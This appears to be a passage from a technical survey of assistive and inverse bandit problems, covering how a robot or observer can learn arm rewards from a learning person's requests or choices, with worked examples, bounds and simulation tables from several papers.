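Suppose there are two arms with a gap of 0.2, and the person asks for the better one 60% of the time. The bound on expected total regret is 0.2/0.0202, or about 10, for any horizon. The exact value is about 2.4 if the robot breaks ties at random. A robot that carried out every request would lose an average of 0.08 per round, or 800 over 10,000 rounds.

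The robot avoids the log T growth in regret of a standard bandit by pulling the most requested arm, because every request is new evidence about which arm is best, whichever arm the robot pulls. The probability that the worse arm has been requested more often after t requests is at most exp(−0.0202t), and these probabilities sum to less than 50 over all rounds.

### How copying can lock in a bad arm

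The same robot can fail badly if the person is still learning. Suppose arm B always gives a reward of 0.4, which the person knows, and arm A gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The person is greedy, meaning they always ask for the arm with the best average so far. They try A first, and with probability 0.3 it gives 0. A's average is now 0, so they ask for B. If the robot breaks ties in favour of the latest request, it pulls B too. B's average stays at 0.4 and A's at 0, so neither of them ever goes back to A. The loss is 0.3 per round on average, or about 3,000 over 10,000 rounds.

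The robot wrongly treats each request for B as independent evidence. After 10,000 rounds it has counted 9,999 requests for B, but they all result from one unlucky pull of A. Chan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that copying the most frequent request can lead to linear regret when the person is a greedy learner.

To prevent this, the robot can reserve some rounds for pulling each arm regardless of the requests. The reserved rounds must go on forever but make up a shrinking share of the total. In the other rounds, the robot pulls the arm that the person has requested most often. The average regret per round then goes to zero if the person asks for the arm with the best average more often than for any other. The person can make random mistakes, and the robot doesn't need to know how they learn.

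For example, the robot could reserve rounds 4, 9, 16 and so on, alternating between A and B. Over 10,000 rounds it would make 49 reserved pulls of B, which would add about 15 to its total regret. The reserved pulls of A would gradually bring A's average close to 0.7, and the person would start asking for A. The robot could be slow to respond, though, because it counts every past request. If the person switched from B to A in round 1,000, the robot would not follow until about round 2,000. The theorem gives no rate at which the average regret falls.

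### Win-stay-lose-shift as a signal

Chan and colleagues show that a robot doesn't always do better with a person who is good at bandit problems. They use a simple rule called win-stay-lose-shift, in which the person asks for the same arm again if the last pull gave a reward of 1, and for a different arm at random if it gave 0.

On its own, the rule does poorly because it ignores everything except the last reward. If arms A and B give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4, the person leaves A after 30% of pulls and B after 60%. They therefore spend a third of all rounds on B, and over 10,000 rounds they earn about 1,000 less reward than if they had always pulled A. Regret grows linearly with the number of rounds because the person never settles on an arm.

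However, a robot that knows the person is following the rule can work out every reward by comparing each request with the arm it has just pulled. If they match, the pull paid 1, and otherwise it paid 0.

| Round | Person asks for | What the robot infers | Robot pulls | Reward, seen only by the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing yet | A | 0 |
| 2 | B | A paid 0 | A | 1 |
| 3 | A | A paid 1 | B | 0 |
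| 4 | A | B paid 0 | A | 1 |
| 5 | A | A paid 1 | | |

The requests in rounds 3 and 4 are the same but reveal different rewards, because the robot had pulled different arms. By round 5 the robot knows that A has produced rewards of 0, 1 and 1, and that B has produced a reward of 0.

The robot learns each reward before its next pull, so it can run any standard bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself. With UCB1, regret over 10,000 rounds would be about 47 by the earlier rough calculation, compared with 1,000 for the person alone. If the robot uses the best strategy for the standard problem, the team achieves the lowest possible regret.

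A less sensible rule would work just as well, such as asking for one arm after every reward of 0 and another after every reward of 1. The result requires binary rewards, because the choice to stay or switch reveals only one bit. It also requires the person to keep following the rule while the robot overrides them, as it does in rounds 2 and 3. A real person might start asking for what they thought the robot would accept.

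### How much the requests must reveal

Chan and colleagues also give a lower limit on the information that a successful team needs. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the requests reduce uncertainty about which arm is best. Suppose each of N arms is equally likely to be best, and the robot pulls a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f(t). The mutual information between the best arm and all requests up to round t must then be at least

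(1 − f(t))·log₂ N − 1.

At the start, the uncertainty about which arm is best is log₂ N bits. Given the robot's choice, there remains at most one bit of uncertainty about whether the choice is right, and at most f(t)·log₂ N bits about which arm is best if it is wrong. The requests must therefore have supplied at least (1 − f(t))·log₂ N − 1 bits.

With four arms and an error probability of 10%, the requests must carry at least 0.8 of the 2 bits. With two arms, the bound is never above zero, so it is uninformative. The bound is loose because it allows a full bit for the uncertainty about whether the robot is right, which is only 0.47 bits when the error probability is 10%. Using the exact value raises the requirement to 1.37 bits for four arms and 0.53 bits for two.

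The person can't pass on information they don't have, so the requests must also carry at least this much information about the rewards the person has seen. A robot that only pulls the arm it currently estimates to be best may leave the person knowing too little to help it. To reach regret of order log T, the team has to sample every arm often enough.

### Experiments with simulated people

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations with four arms, 50 rounds and rewards of 0 or 1. The robot was a neural network with a memory of past requests and pulls. The researchers trained it separately for each of several simulated people. They used the rewards to score the robot during training but never included them in its input.

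One simulated person was ε-greedy, asking for the arm with the best average 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise. Others used win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling, or the upper credible limit (UCL), a noisy optimistic rule that psychologists have used to model people. The last used the Gittins index, the Bayes-optimal strategy for a standard bandit with discounted rewards. The researchers also trained a robot for a person who already knows the best arm and makes random mistakes.

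The table shows the average change in total reward compared with having no robot, rounded to one decimal place. Each row is a simulated person, and each column is the kind of person the robot had trained with.

| Actual person | ε-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | UCL | Gittins | Knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.1 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −0.1 | −4.0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
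| Thompson | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| UCL | 1.8 | −1.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Gittins | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −1.5 |

With the right training, the robot helped every player except the Gittins player. The win-stay-lose-shift player improved most, reaching a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the Gittins player reached without help. The Gittins player's loss of 0.7 must come from imperfect training, because a robot that followed every request would have lost nothing.

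Training a robot for the wrong kind of person often did harm. The robot that assumed the person already knew the best arm made every learner worse off except the UCL player. The ε-greedy player benefited only from the robot trained for them. A wrong model of learning was usually better than assuming no learning, but the robot trained for the Gittins player, for example, did worse than the one that assumed no learning with three of the other four people. The robot trained for the ε-greedy player was the safest choice, since it helped all four people who had room to improve.

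A separate test measured how well an observer could estimate the arms' success rates from five requests. If the observer wrongly assumed that an ε-greedy, Thompson or UCL player already knew the best arm, its estimate was worse than the uniform prior it started with.

Mutual information predicted which people were easy to help. Across a dozen rules, the mutual information in the first five requests had a correlation of −0.82 with the team's regret. People who followed less random versions of ε-greedy and Thompson sampling were easier to help, because the same experience then always led to the same request.

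In another version of the task, the robot decided in each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person choose. It learned to try all the arms first, then watch what the person chose, and finally pull the arm they seemed to prefer. A robot trained for someone who already knew the best arm skipped the first stage. Win-stay-lose-shift was less useful here because the person's choices determined which arm was pulled, as well as giving the robot information.

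None of these experiments involved real people, and the robot assumed either the simulated person's actual learning rule or a specific wrong one. Because assuming the wrong rule can make the robot's help harmful, Chan and colleagues call for more research on how people actually learn.

### Predicting a low-regret agent

In other methods, the observer watches the learner without influencing what it experiences. Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019), in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*, wanted to predict how advertisers would react if a company such as Google changed the rules of its ad auctions. In their model, an agent chooses among k arms whose costs change from round to round. Everyone sees the costs, but only the agent sees each arm's value. The observer predicts an arm in each round, and the observer's regret is what it would have lost by playing the arms it predicted.

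The observer knows a limit f(t) on the agent's regret up to any round t, and assumes nothing else about the agent's behaviour. It keeps track of all the values consistent with the agent's choices and this limit, then predicts the arm that is best under the largest share of them.

An observer watches an agent that never makes mistakes choose between two arms, A and B. If the agent picks A when A costs 0.2 more than B, but picks B when A costs 0.6 more, then A is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 more than B. If all values between 0 and 1 were equally plausible at the start, the observer now predicts A whenever its extra cost is below about 0.37. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities. Because costs are in known units, the observer can learn how much more A is worth from the agent's choices, whereas with a Boltzmann teacher the observer can learn this only from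 the teacher's mistakes.

An agent that is still learning may choose badly, so a single choice rules out fewer possible utilities. Suppose its total regret is at most 5, and it repeatedly picks A when A costs 0.6 more than the alternative. If A were worth only 0.2 more, each such choice would add 0.4 to its regret. Twelve of these choices would add 4.8, which is within the limit, but a thirteenth would bring the total to 5.2 and rule out a difference of 0.2.

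Alaei and colleagues prove that the observer's regret is at most of order

k⁴·(f(T) + 1)·log T.

The bound grows only slightly faster than the limit on the agent's own regret, but its constants are large. Even with two arms and a perfect agent, it is about 20,000 for 10,000 rounds. The best known lower bound is k/4, from a case where the agent can choose between only two arms in each round and the observer knows nothing about either. Nobody has closed the gap between the k in this lower bound and the k⁴ in the upper bound.

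This work builds on a method that Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos published in 2015 for estimating what a bidder thinks an ad slot is worth. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains how to apply the method when the analyst doesn't know the bidder's regret. Suppose a higher bid would have won an extra 10% of auctions and raised the average payment per auction by 0.05, while a lower bid would have won 10% fewer and saved 0.03. A bidder with no regret must value a win between 0.3 and 0.5. If the bidder's average regret per auction could be 0.01, the range widens to 0.2 to 0.6. The analyst can plot every pair of value and regret that is consistent with the data, and choose the value that implies the least regret. Hartline reports that a refinement of the method predicted people's behaviour in laboratory auctions better than classical economic models did.

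### Recovering rewards in an inverse bandit

In an inverse bandit, the observer sees only which arms the learner pulls and tries to work out the rewards. There are no changing costs from which to infer the size of the gaps between the arms' rewards. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that the observer can instead infer the gaps from how the learner explores, if the observer knows which algorithm the learner is using.

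In the earlier UCB1 example, the learner had pulled arm A 900 times and arm B 80 times after 980 rounds, then pulled B fourteen more times before returning to A. When it returned, the two scores must have been almost equal, so the gap between the averages was about the difference between the confidence radii. An observer can calculate the radii from the pull counts, without seeing any rewards. They are 0.443 for B and 0.143 for A, which gives a gap of 0.30, the true value. An observer who doesn't know the constant in the radius can still tell that one arm is, say, twice as far behind as another.

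A good learner is harder to learn from because it rarely pulls bad arms. Guo and colleagues prove that no method can estimate an arm's mean with an error much below 1/√n in the worst case, where n is the expected number of pulls of that arm. Their estimators for UCB and for arm-elimination algorithms come within a logarithmic factor of this bound. But a learner with logarithmic regret pulls a bad arm only about log T times in T rounds. Extending the horizon from 10,000 rounds to 100 million doubles log T and reduces the error by only about 30%. A learner that deliberately explored more would have higher regret, but an observer could estimate the differences between the arms' means much faster.

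A learner that explores at random for T^(2/3) rounds and then commits to one arm has sublinear regret, but its pulls reveal only which arm it chose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that an observer who knows only that the learner has regret of at most f(T) can't reliably estimate the size of the rewards. The observer can still keep its own regret to at most 1 + f(T) by copying the learner's previous choice.

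Copying the learner is safe here, unlike in the assistive bandit, because the observer doesn't affect what the learner finds out. But the observer has no guarantee of doing better than the learner, whereas in the assistive bandit a robot and a learner can perform very well as a team even if the learner would have linear regret alone.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for a learner who follows the Boltzmann formula and whose reward estimates become accurate over time. If the observer knows β and the sum of all the rewards, it can work out each reward from how often the learner pulls each arm. For example, with β = 5 and a gap of 0.3 between two arms, the learner ends up choosing the better arm 82% of the time, and inverting the formula recovers the gap. The learner's continuing mistakes reveal the gap, but they also make regret grow linearly, to about 550 over 10,000 rounds.

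Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner currently believes about the gaps, which may differ from the truth. They study randomised learners similar to Thompson sampling. Such a learner pulls arm a with probability

q(a) = v((m(a) − κ) / s(a)),

where m(a) is its estimate of the arm's mean, s(a) its uncertainty about that estimate, v a known increasing function, and κ a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer can calculate s(a) from the pull counts if it knows the learner's prior uncertainty and the variance of the rewards. It then solves for m(a), and κ cancels out when it subtracts one arm's estimate from another's.

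Suppose v is the cumulative normal distribution, and the learner pulls A rather than B with probability 0.8. If its uncertainties about A and B are 0.1 and 0.2, it must believe that A is better by 0.84 × (0.1 + 0.2), or about 0.25. The method becomes unreliable when the learner is nearly certain. If the probability of pulling A is 0.999 and the observer estimates it as 0.99, the inferred gap falls from 0.93 to 0.70. The same error near a probability of 0.5 would change the inferred gap by less than 0.01.

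A single pull doesn't reveal how likely the learner was to choose that arm, so Petriconi and colleagues count its choices over a batch of rounds and let it update its beliefs only between batches. With four arms, 20,000 rounds and batches of 500, their guarantee at 95% confidence covers only rounds in which the learner's chosen arm and its most-pulled arm both have probabilities above about 19%. All other rounds count as having zero error, so the reported average error falls as the learner settles on one arm, even if the estimates don't improve. In their simulations, the error in the covered rounds levelled off above zero.

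The table lists what each method assumes about the learner and what it achieves in return.

| Method | Assumption about the learner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, scheduled exploration | Asks most often for the arm with the best average | Average regret goes to zero |
| Chan and colleagues, win-stay-lose-shift | Follows the rule exactly, with rewards of 0 or 1 | Lowest possible standard regret |
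| Alaei and colleagues | Regret stays below a known limit as costs change | Regret close to that limit, up to log T and k⁴ |
| Guo and colleagues | Uses a known UCB or elimination algorithm | Estimates of every gap |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, low regret | Has sublinear regret | Regret about equal to the learner's |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Boltzmann | Has a known β and increasingly accurate estimates | Estimates of every reward, if their sum is known |
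| Petriconi and colleagues | Behaves much like a known randomised algorithm | The learner's own estimates of the gaps, while it explores |

### When the assistant sees the reward

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who knows their own preference, which can change from round to round and which the assistant can't see. The person acts first, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive and see a reward that depends on the preference and the two actions. The person's action therefore affects the reward directly and also signals the preference, as requests do in the assistive bandit. The problem is difficult because the two start without a shared code for these signals.

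If the person has ten possible preferences, and the person and the assistant have five actions each, there are about 30 billion possible codes, or pairs of strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the person repeatedly calculate a good joint plan but rarely change it, so that the assistant has time to learn the best response to each action. Regret is then of order T^(3/4), or √T if the two agree in advance which sequences of the person's actions represent which of the assistant's strategies.

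These rates are for regret against only 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint strategy's reward. If the best pair of strategies earns 9,000, the benchmark is about 5,700. No efficient algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee also requires the person to follow their half of the algorithm, whereas a robot helping a win-stay-lose-shift player only has to understand a habit the person already has.
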